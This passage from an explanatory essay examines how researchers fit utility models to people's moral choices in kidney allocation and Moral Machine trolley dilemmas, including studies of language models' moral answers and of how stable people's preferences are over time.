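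The comparison favours the sampling program because it optimises the same draws that Freedman then uses to judge it, which the other two programs do not use. A fairer test would leave some respondents out of the fit and measure how well each program's decisions match their answers. Even a good result on that test would not show whether people want an exchange to work this way. A defender can say that sampling gives minority views a share of the decisions, where a single ranking would give them none. A critic can reply that two patients with identical medical records may fare differently because the program drew different weights.

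The survey forced every respondent to choose, so sampling does not represent indecision either. Every set of weights the program draws, together with its random error term, also ranks one patient above the other. The program behaves a little like a lottery, but only because respondents disagreed, and none of them could choose a lottery in the survey. Differences in belief may also appear in the fitted distribution as differences in values. Two respondents who care equally about years of life will have different weights on drinking if one thinks it is more dangerous than the other does.

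### Language models and the coin flip

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine large language models to choose who should get a kidney and compared their answers with people's. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and three versions of Gemini. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Some of the questions described patients by age, drinking and number of dependents, which the earlier survey had left out. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents when the two were otherwise alike. So people use this information when they have it, even though only 18 in 100 had thought to mention it. The models usually agreed with the majority about age and drinking but not about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer dependents, and some other models were inconsistent.

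The models' answers also changed when Dickerson and colleagues reordered the questions, swapped the two patients' positions or removed the record of earlier questions from the prompt. Almost all the answers that changed involved patients with different numbers of dependents. In a separate test with the eight patients from the earlier survey, removing that record made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switch from putting drinking before age to putting age before drinking. Weights fitted to either set of answers would look precise but would depend on how the conversation was set up.

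With the record in place, all the models agreed with people about the two best and the two worst of the eight patients. Many of the models put drinking before age, while people on the whole did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Based on how often each patient won overall, Dickerson and colleagues contrast this rigid priority with people's more flexible judgments. The contrast is less clear in the raw votes, where a majority of people also chose the younger patient in every pair that differed in age. Still, a minority of people chose the older patient, which the DeepSeek models never did. For example, 138 people chose the old, healthy light drinker over the young heavy drinker with cancer.

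The models' answers also varied less than people's on the questions about dependents. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs. Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with repeated answers from a single model, which could seem unfair, by arguing that a hospital or public body would probably query one system repeatedly, so the spread of that system's answers is what matters. That seems right if the aim is to represent public opinion, but the spread matters less if the aim is to give every patient the same treatment.

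Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the questions, but the models hardly used it at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people did. It made little difference for most models when the researchers reworded the option to say that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the respondent needed more information. The last wording is especially useful for finding omitted attributes, because choosing it indicates that the description leaves out something important.

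Additional training made four smaller language models' choices more like people's. Dickerson and colleagues used the choices of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, training the models on each person's first 30 answers and testing them on the last ten. When the only options were the two patients, accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. A decision tree, a much simpler program that learns a series of yes-or-no tests, reached 78% after learning only from the same choices, so the language models' general knowledge gave them no advantage over it. A program that makes the same prediction for everyone will be wrong about some people when they disagree, which may explain why none of the programs reached 80%.

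With coin flips allowed, the best of the four models reached 66%. The models learned to flip coins, but not when to do so. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

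## Choice experiments with trolley-style dilemmas

The kidney survey varied three attributes and had 289 respondents, while the Moral Machine varied nine and had millions, enough to look for interactions between attributes that a small survey could not detect. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyses a version in which visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

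Participants chose to take part rather than being sampled. The site went online in June 2016 and spread as users shared their results. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. Most users were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American respondents to match census data did not change the direction or order of the effects, except for one of the weakest.

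Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or large people, and high or low social status. The last was completely random. The dilemmas also varied in which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a doctor, a pregnant woman, a criminal and a cat. About 26 million combinations were possible.

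### What the effect sizes measure

Awad and colleagues summarise each attribute by its average marginal component effect, or AMCE, a standard measure in surveys that vary many attributes at once. Let $Y$ be 1 if a respondent spares a group and 0 otherwise, let $x_k$ be 1 if the group has attribute *k*, such as being young, and let $t$ be one combination of the other attributes. Then

$$\text{AMCE}_k = \sum_t \Big(E[Y \mid x_k = 1, t] - E[Y \mid x_k = 0, t]\Big)P(t)$$

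The analyst calculates how much being young changes a group's chance of survival in each setting, then averages these changes across the settings.

Respondents most strongly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured, in descending order of strength, people crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course. The effect of age was 0.49, which means that respondents choosing between a younger and an older group spared the younger about 74.5% of the time and the older about 25.5%. The effect of staying on course was 0.06, which means that respondents chose it about 53% of the time.

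An AMCE depends on which dilemmas the researchers chose, and it is not a weight in a utility function. Awad and colleagues point out that adding dilemmas between two groups of the same kind would halve most of the effects. A young group facing another young group survives half the time. If such dilemmas were as common as the others, a young group's overall chance of survival would be halfway between 74.5% and 50%, or about 62%, and an old group's would be about 38%. The effect of age would drop to about 0.245 even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

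The average also doesn't show how opinions are distributed. An effect of 0.49 could come from a population in which everybody leans towards the young, or from one in which 49% of people always spare the young and the other 51% ignore age. In the second population, most people want a car that ignores age.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues standardised the nine effects for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped the countries by similarity into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for humans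 over pets and a stronger one for women and for fit people. The clusters barely differed on sparing pedestrians over passengers or on sparing people who cross legally.

Respondents from countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, gave answers closer to those of Americans (a rank correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues treat such patterns as evidence that the data are reliable despite the self-selected sample. The patterns do suggest that people were not clicking carelessly, since careless answers would be unlikely to vary with culture. But a sample of young, educated internet users could reproduce the differences between countries and still give a wrong estimate of the level of support for a policy within each.

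Responses to illegal crossing show how hard it is to apply weights estimated in one country to another. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because these respondents are used to seeing rules broken. If so, respondents in some countries take crossing on a red light as a sign of recklessness, while respondents in others infer almost nothing from it. The weight on crossing illegally would then differ between these countries even if their people held the same view of recklessness.

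### One model for each respondent

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted utility functions to the same website's data. They describe an outcome by counting who survives, then translate the characters into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor, for instance, counts as one female and one doctor. If $\Theta$ is the list of counts and $A$ is the table that translates characters into features, the utility of an outcome is

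$$u(\Theta) = w^{\top}A\Theta$$

and the probability of swerving is $\sigma(u(\Theta_{\text{swerve}}) - u(\Theta_{\text{stay}}))$, the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Each respondent has their own weights, drawn from a normal distribution, as in Freedman's kidney model with sampled weights. Here the distribution's mean represents the norm of the respondent's group. This hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the individuals' weights and the group's norm together, using each to inform the other. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about infants shifts the estimates for both.

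Kim and colleagues tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people, fitting it to each person's first eight answers and predicting the remaining five. Its accuracy rose as the sample grew. A version that treated each respondent in isolation did not improve, because it could not use other people's answers to predict that respondent's.

Sharing information in this way makes eight answers enough. Eight choices between two options cannot determine 18 weights by themselves, so the model uses the group's answers to fill in whatever a respondent's own answers leave open. As a result, someone with unusual views about a matter that never came up in those eight dilemmas will look typical. This does little harm to average accuracy, but it weakens any claim that the model has found that person's moral principles.

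Kim and colleagues also report that people took longer over dilemmas in which the fitted utilities were nearly equal, and interpret slow answers as a sign of indifference. Slow answers could just as well be a sign of conflict, since a respondent choosing between her mother and 1,000 strangers would presumably also answer slowly.

### From many models to one decision

Predicting individuals still leaves open what the car should do. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed a complete procedure and ran it on 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. They fit a separate linear utility function to every voter, with normally distributed noise in place of the Bradley–Terry kind, so that a voter with weights $\beta$ prefers *x* to *z* with probability

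$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta^{\top}(x - z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They then combine the voters' weights into one average set, $\hat\beta$. When a car faces a dilemma, this summary stands in for the electorate, and a voting rule picks the winner. The vote takes place only if every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

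Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their noise model, the option with the highest average utility is always a winner (possibly tied) under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Plurality voting and the Borda count both qualify. Although these rules can produce different winners in other settings, the designer's choice among them doesn't matter here, and the car can maximise $\hat\beta^{\top}x$ without holding an election.

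The theorem applies to the imaginary electorate that the summary describes, which may differ from the real one. Suppose three voters give youth weights of 1, 1 and −3. Two of the three would spare a young person over an otherwise identical old one, but the average weight is −1/3, so the car spares the old person. The third voter's larger weight could reflect a stronger preference, which might justify this result, or merely more consistent answers.

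Awad has said that the experiment was meant to be purely descriptive. The philosopher Travis LaCroix points out in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that Awad and two of his co-authors on the experiment also helped write this proposal to automate decisions using the data.

### What a neural network noticed

With so many answers, researchers can test whether a sum of weights fits at all. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did this with the 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their baseline, the hybrid model, gives each of the 20 characters a utility, adds up the utilities for each side, and subtracts a penalty for swerving and another for crossing illegally. They compared it with a neural network, which can learn almost any pattern but has thousands of parameters that are hard to interpret.

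To improve the simple model, Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where it disagreed with the network. Whenever they saw a pattern in the disagreements, they added a term for it and fitted the model again. They used the network for comparison because, as they show, many of the dilemmas where the simple model errs most in a huge data set are flukes. In the worst one, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats, although in 44 closely similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network had learned from all the similar cases, so a fluke in one of them affected its predictions less.

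| Model | Accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally only | 63.0% |
| Character utilities only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of the two | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with terms for the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With two-way and three-way interactions as well | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The simple sum came within 1.2 percentage points of the network's average accuracy, but its errors were concentrated in particular kinds of case. When a car was heading for people crossing illegally and could swerve into animals crossing legally, the hybrid model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for breaking the law, and together they outweighed the difference between a human and an animal. For one such dilemma, it predicted that 70% of respondents would let the car kill the humans, but only about 30% did. Respondents seem to have applied something closer to a rule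 that humans come before animals, regardless of who is crossing legally.

The researchers also found subtler interactions, which they confirmed in new experiments. In one, they asked people to choose between a child and an old person, then added an adult to each side. If each side's value were the sum of its members' values, the two adults would cancel out. They roughly did when the child was crossing legally, but when the child's side was crossing illegally, respondents penalised it more heavily if it included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people don't hold children responsible for ignoring a signal. Three of the four differences they had predicted for this experiment were statistically significant.

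In another experiment, respondents chose between saving humans and saving dogs. They saved a criminal 11 to 28 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary adult. The rule that humans come first evidently did not fully extend to criminals. A model that includes this exception predicts moral judgments better but does not improve on them.

Agrawal and colleagues also give an upper bound of 80.4%, the accuracy of a table that looks up the most common answer to each dilemma. The remaining 3.6 points should not be attributed to further interactions, because the researchers tested the table on the same answers they used to build it, which inflates its accuracy. For example, the table is always right about a dilemma with a single respondent. Most of the other errors must come from people who disagree with each other or answer carelessly, and no description of the dilemma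 could remove those. The network also can't reveal a consideration that the dilemmas leave out, because it uses only the same characters and signals as the simple model.

### What the dilemmas leave out

Every outcome in the experiment is certain. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic but say it kept the project manageable. The site had icons for injuries and unknown outcomes, but used them only in a mode where visitors designed their own scenarios.

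The omission matters because very different attitudes to risk give the same answers when nothing is uncertain. One respondent might want the car to minimise expected deaths. Another might want it to minimise the greatest risk it imposes on any one person, and to consider expected deaths only when those risks are equal. In the Moral Machine somebody always dies for certain, so the greatest risk is 100% whichever option the car takes, and the two respondents agree about every dilemma. Its forty million answers therefore cannot show which attitude is typical, and more answers of the same kind would not help. The two respondents would disagree if a car had to expose either five pedestrians to a 20% risk of death each or one pedestrian to a risk of 80%. The first would want it to endanger the single pedestrian, because that lowers expected deaths from 1.0 to 0.8, while the second would want it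 to endanger the five, because nobody would then face a risk above 20%.

The dilemmas represent fault only through the traffic signal. A pedestrian crossing on red may be drunk, may be chasing a toddler or may have misread the light, but respondents don't learn which. They also don't learn why the brakes failed, though many people would think it relevant that the passengers had skipped a service or that the manufacturer had ignored a defect. Nobody in the dilemmas intends anything, although the classic trolley literature emphasizes the difference between killing someone as a means and killing someone as a side effect. The website did offer three of the standard trolley cases, but in a separate mode that the published analysis does not cover.

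Respondents are also strangers to everyone in the picture. Awad and colleagues did not vary this because their earlier work had found no strong effect of family relationships. That is some evidence that relationships matter little, but people could easily answer differently when asked whom they would personally save rather than which car they want on the road.

When a description omits a detail, respondents fill it in, as they did with the patients' ages in the kidney survey. Agrawal and colleagues may have found another example in dilemmas with no crossing signal. Respondents treated an athlete or a woman in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian, but treated a large person or a man almost as if he were crossing illegally. The researchers conjecture that people gave the benefit of the doubt to those they already wanted to save. If so, beliefs about fault in these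 dilemmas depend partly on the preferences the model is meant to measure, and adding fault as an attribute would not cleanly separate the two.

### When respondents can ask for equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave participants no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this made people appear to favor unequal treatment. In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered general questions, such as whether self-driving cars should kill children to save elderly people or the reverse. About half could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

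When people could not choose equal treatment, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When they had that option, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally, and about 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of lives.

These figures don't contradict each other, because a slight inclination that most people share looks like a strong preference when everyone must name one group. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the site had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The answers might well have revealed a racial bias, but they would hardly have shown that people want racist cars. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice, so the utility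 functions fitted to the data don't simply represent the values people hold.

In a reply published alongside, Awad and his co-authors object that the first two options mention killing and the third does not. They argue that the third could be described just as accurately as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, and that fewer people would then choose it. A second study by Bigman and Gray provides some evidence for this. It replaced the third option with one in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support remained high, at 92.6% for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. On lawfulness, however, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

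The reply also argues that people who reject age distinctions could have ignored age in the original dilemmas, and that the effect would have vanished if millions had done so. It would have vanished only if nearly everyone had ignored age. The mixture of 49% and 51% shows that a large effect can survive even when a majority ignores the attribute.

Better evidence comes from previously unpublished data from Awad and colleagues. After answering 13 dilemmas, users could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it ought to matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. Answers leaned clearly to one side for species, number of lives, age and lawfulness. The slider and dilemma results differed only for social status, where people had favoured executives over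 homeless people in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. On gender, fitness and status, both find that most people choose equal treatment when they can. They still disagree about age, and neither data set is enough to resolve this. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have anchored the answers, and the users were self-selected. Bigman and Gray had more representative samples, but their label for equality was more attractive. Offering both groups a neutrally worded midpoint, with no starting position, would be an inexpensive way to resolve the disagreement about age.

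"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous, since a car might ignore age, hold a lottery between the two groups, or aim for young and old people to suffer a proportionate share of the harm over many crashes. If older people cross more slowly and so are more often in the way, a car that ignores age will still hit more of them. In their third study, Bigman and Gray came closer to asking about the rule as a whole. They described two cars, one that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and one that also considers age, gender and status. Of 993 respondents, 89.9% would allow the first car on the road rather than the second.

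### What a vehicle can detect and what the rules allow

The dilemmas label every character correctly, but a real vehicle must infer what is around it from cameras, radar and often laser scanners. It can usually count people and tell a person from a car, and it has to read traffic signals anyway. It may be able to tell a small child from an adult by size. An executive and a homeless person differ visibly only in clothing, if at all, and a criminal looks like anyone else.

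Detection errors change how much an attribute should count, even for someone who accepts the survey's weights. Suppose being young is worth 1 point, young and old pedestrians are equally common, and the vehicle classifies each correctly 80% of the time. A pedestrian labeled young is young with probability 0.8, and one labeled old is young with probability 0.2, so the expected difference between them is 0.6 points, not 1. If the vehicle counts people almost perfectly, a designer who copies the survey's weights will give age too much influence relative to the number of lives.

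As Awad and colleagues report, Rule 7 of the 2017 guidelines from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving puts human life above animal life, in agreement with the survey. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with respondents' preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. It also leaves open whether a vehicle may be programmed to sacrifice a few people to save many, but prohibits people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who aren't involved. Awad and colleagues warn that governments that adopt Rule 9 will have to explain themselves when a vehicle kills a child to spare an adult, though they don't claim that public opinion should override the rule.

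Lawmakers have since followed the commission. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving bars a vehicle's system from weighing people by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one or another of them. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and also forbids the vehicle to put its occupants' safety above that of people outside. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead ties its safety principles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, without ranking potential victims.

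Developers of self-driving cars have also mostly declined to rank human lives. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, told *The Guardian* that the right response is almost always to brake hard. After press reports the same year that its cars would put their occupants first, Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives against one another.

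Banning personal features does not by itself stop them from affecting how a vehicle behaves. The system should still recognise children and slow down when it detects one, because they are more likely to run into the road. This uses age to improve a prediction without placing a value on anyone's life. But if designers train the system to minimise a measure of harm that counts years of life lost or the cost of injuries, age can influence its decisions through that measure even though no rule mentions age.

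### Whether such dilemmas should inform design

Several philosophers think these experiments are misconceived. In 2016 Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids listed three differences between trolley cases and the programming of vehicles. A bystander at a switch decides alone and in a moment, but many people plan a vehicle's behaviour years in advance. Trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which matters a great deal after a real crash. They also have stipulated outcomes, while designers have to deal with risk.

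Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that a vehicle will hardly ever face such a case, because it would need enough control to determine whom it hits but not enough to avoid a collision. He thinks the ethical questions worth attention arise in ordinary driving, such as how fast to approach a crossing when parked cars block the view. These decisions spread small risks over millions of journeys. He also doubts that designers can simply write a moral principle into a system that learns its behaviour from data.

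Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He thinks it matters little that they are rare or unrealistic, because they are meant to isolate a factor so that people can judge whether it is morally relevant, much as a laboratory experiment isolates a cause. They can still be useful when outcomes are risky rather than certain, because a designer who wants to trade a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another needs some view about how bad the possible outcomes are. Somebody also chooses the objective that a learning system is trained to pursue, and a moral principle can guide that choice.

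This seems right, in that trolley cases can help designers find out that a consideration matters. But an optimiser also needs a number for how much it matters, which is much harder to get from these cases. The two respondents agree about every case with certain outcomes but disagree about the five pedestrians at 20% risk, so views about outcomes do not determine how to handle risk. Kagan's warning about varying one factor at a time also applies. If responsibility interacts with the number of lives, as the results about children crossing illegally suggest it might, a weight estimated from cases without responsibility may be wrong in cases with it.

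LaCroix's objection is narrower. He accepts that moral dilemmas have a place in machine ethics but objects to using them as benchmarks, tests that are supposed to show whether a machine decides ethically. A benchmark needs correct answers, and philosophers use dilemmas because the correct answer is in dispute. If the majority's answer is used instead, the benchmark measures agreement with the majority rather than ethics. A supporter of Noothigattu and colleagues would reply that agreement is the best available standard when ethicists can't settle the question. But that is a substantive claim about legitimacy, and a high score on the Moral Machine's data is not evidence for it.

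### The same dilemmas put to language models

Researchers have nonetheless begun to use the data in this way on large language models. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. They estimated each model's AMCEs and measured how far these were from the human ones. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close, and larger open models tended to be closer than smaller ones. But newer versions of a model were not reliably closer than older ones, and many models weighted particular principles far more heavily than people do.

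Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated such dilemmas into more than 100 languages for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025) and tested 19 models on six of the nine attributes. How closely a model matched human preferences varied considerably with the language of the question. A researcher who reports the weights a model gives these attributes therefore also needs to specify the language.

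Even within English, a small change in wording can reverse a model's answer. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared language models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with American respondents in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models favoured inaction more strongly than the respondents did. Unlike the respondents, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so they could recommend an act when asked whether to refrain from it but reject it when asked whether to do it. An analyst who only asked whether to act would mistake the bias towards "no" for a moral weight on inaction.

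All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may be more consistent. Either way, researchers can easily avoid the confound by asking every question in both forms and fitting a separate term for the word "no".

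## Repeated surveys and interviews on how people reach moral choices

Most estimates so far come from people surveyed only once. Weights fitted to their answers are reliable only if those people would have answered similarly a week later. Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere have tested this by repeatedly asking people about the same kidney patients and asking others to explain their choices.

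### The same patients on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' sides and the order of the attributes so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. Three of the six were meant to be easy choices and three hard ones. The analysis included 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, which showed each of the six pairs twice per session.

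A person's stability on a pair is the share of times they chose the patient they chose more often. On the easy pairs, it averaged at least 99%. On the hard pairs in the second study, it was 86–88%. Only one of the hard pairs in the first study divided people as much as intended, and stability on that pair was 90%. According to the abstract, people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10–18% of the time, but the tables support a range of 10–14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study chose the same patient every time on each of the six pairs.

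The lowest possible stability score is 50%, so 86% shows less consistency than it may seem to. Somebody who flipped a coin at all 20 showings of a pair would average about 59%, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. A score of 86% is therefore about a third of the way from perfect consistency to coin flipping. Given how much people varied, two answers picked at random from the same person on one of these pairs would differ about one time in five. That rate is at the upper end of the range Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 for trolley-type dilemmas, where 8–20% of people reversed their judgment about sacrificing some people to save others.

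Haste doesn't seem to explain why people departed from their usual choices. When the second study asked people to confirm each choice, they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6.

Difficulty is a better explanation for the unstable answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and calculated the gap between its scores for the two patients in each pair. Answers were less stable when the gap was small, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability on the hard pairs. The fitting method produces part of this correlation, because the model was fitted to answers that included the repeated pairs, so a person who splits evenly over a pair pulls its two scores together. But a later, larger survey found the same association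 using weights fitted only to other pairs.

A Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again, since it treats a choice between two patients with equal scores as a coin toss. Changed answers alone therefore don't refute the model. Some people may also be indifferent between two patients and pick either one, which is a stable policy even if their answers vary. Changes in people's weights between sessions would be a more serious problem for the model.

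Boerstler and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The models were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
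| Simulated person who always follows one rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The last row, for a simulated person, shows how much models disagree merely because each one learns from so few answers. Models of real people agree much less, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated person never makes a random choice. Models of a real person with fixed weights and ordinary noise would also agree less, so a fairer benchmark would add as much noise to the simulation as real people show when they answer the same pair more than once.

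The table's comparison of how much people agree with themselves and with strangers is also uneven. Self-agreement seems only about six percentage points higher, but the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, and models with more data are less erratic.

### Separating drift from noise

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions about two days apart. The patients now had eight attributes. People departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

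The new survey measures the stability of answers separately from the stability of the fitted models. For the second, Keswani and colleagues fit a logistic model to each session and compare the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs. They then correct for chance:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

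If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

The best evidence of drift is that the models from two sessions agreed less as the gap between the sessions grew. If people had fixed weights and merely answered noisily, the models should agree equally well whether the gap was two days or eight. The correlation is weak, at −0.12, and people also had more practice by the later sessions, so it could reflect experience with the task more than the passage of time.

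Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on both measures.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few attributes, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more attributes, then simplified |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many attributes in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many attributes, with shifting importance |

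The split is at the median, so about half the sample counts as unstable on each measure, however steady people are overall. The evidence for shifting importance in the last group is also weaker than it looks, because the measure adds up squared changes from session to session and so rises over time even if only the estimation error changes.

Instability made people's answers harder to predict. A neural network fitted to each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, a small language model, trained on everyone's answers together. Noise alone could produce such differences, because random variation in answers can't be predicted.

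Drift, by contrast, should make a model less accurate over time. In the last group, the error rate rose significantly over time for three of the four training sessions tested. For a model fitted to the first session, the paper's regression implies a rise of about 4 points between the 10th and the 240th later question, if its logarithms are natural. The same model was already about 10 points worse for this group than for the most stable one. Over about a week, then, drift seems to have reduced accuracy less than noise did. Drift could matter much more over the years that an allocation policy might be in force, but nobody in this work has tested that.

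Researchers who detect drift still have to decide whether a machine should follow it. People who came to use fewer attributes may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they cared about, which would favor their later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record why a person changed.

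The researchers also asked those who completed all five sessions how much each attribute had mattered. These ratings differed most from the fitted importance of the attributes among people with the steadiest answers, apparently because they used few attributes but reported that more were relevant. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the attributes instead of rating them. Still, a model can predict somebody's answers well and leave out things they say matter.

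### What interviewees said they were doing

In the interview study mentioned earlier, Keswani and colleagues spoke to 20 members of the US public in 2024. Interviewees imagined serving on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which attributes should count, then talked through three pairs of patients. Two were hard pairs from the first repeated survey.

Ten of the 20 respondents used thresholds or other non-linear treatments of an attribute. One considered only whether a person had dependents, not how many. To this respondent, the suffering of one child who loses a parent and that of two children were both enormous, and weighing one against the other seemed wrong. Suppose such a respondent gives 2 points for having any dependents. The straight line that best fits the values 0, 2 and 2 for no, one and two dependents rises by 1 point per dependent.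 It undervalues the first dependent by half and adds a point for the second, so a machine using it would favour a parent of two over a parent of one when the respondent sees no difference.

Another interviewee cared about waiting time mainly once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis, which does the work of failed kidneys, survive 5–10 years on average, and several people used this figure to decide when waiting should count. With a constant weight per year, going from one year to two would matter as much as going from five to six. The threshold also depends on the briefing, and people who hadn't heard the figure might have chosen a different threshold or none.

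A third interviewee thought that child dependents should count only if the children were young. Since the descriptions didn't give the children's ages, this person was willing to use the patient's age as a stand-in. An additive utility function can represent the first two patterns if each attribute's contribution can follow a curve or a step, but it can't represent this one, because the value of having dependents varies with the patient's age.

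Some interviewees compared patients in a way that no utility function can reproduce. Seven ignored small differences between two patients. Another put years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years. Patient *X* would gain 18 years and has no dependents, *Y* would gain 15 and has one, and *Z* would gain 12 and has two. This interviewee would choose *Y* over *X* and *Z* over *Y*, because dependents decide when the years are close, but *X* over *Z*, because a six-year difference is not close. Someone who follows this rule without random error has circular preferences, although each choice is easy to understand.

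Most interviewees said that adding up weighted attributes described their approach well, but they could give only relative weights, not exact ones. This gives the standard method some support, but people who had just heard the method described and found it reasonable would probably say the same. Some interviewees also confused how they had decided with how they thought a policy should decide.

Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the operation shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. When asked for their reasons, two others reconsidered whether dependents were important. An interview can therefore reveal learning that a survey misses, but the questions may also have caused some of it.

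Thirteen interviewees thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, 17 urged caution, and many wanted human oversight. One hoped that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare people the guilt. Another worried that a machine wouldn't rank priorities the way they did. This objection is to the machine's reasoning, so it would remain even if the machine usually picked the right patient.

These counts don't measure how common each way of thinking is. Even if the 20 people had been a random sample, ten out of 20 would be compatible with a population share anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The interviews do show that some people reason in these ways, at least by their own accounts, which may leave out considerations they used without noticing.

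### Looking forward and looking back

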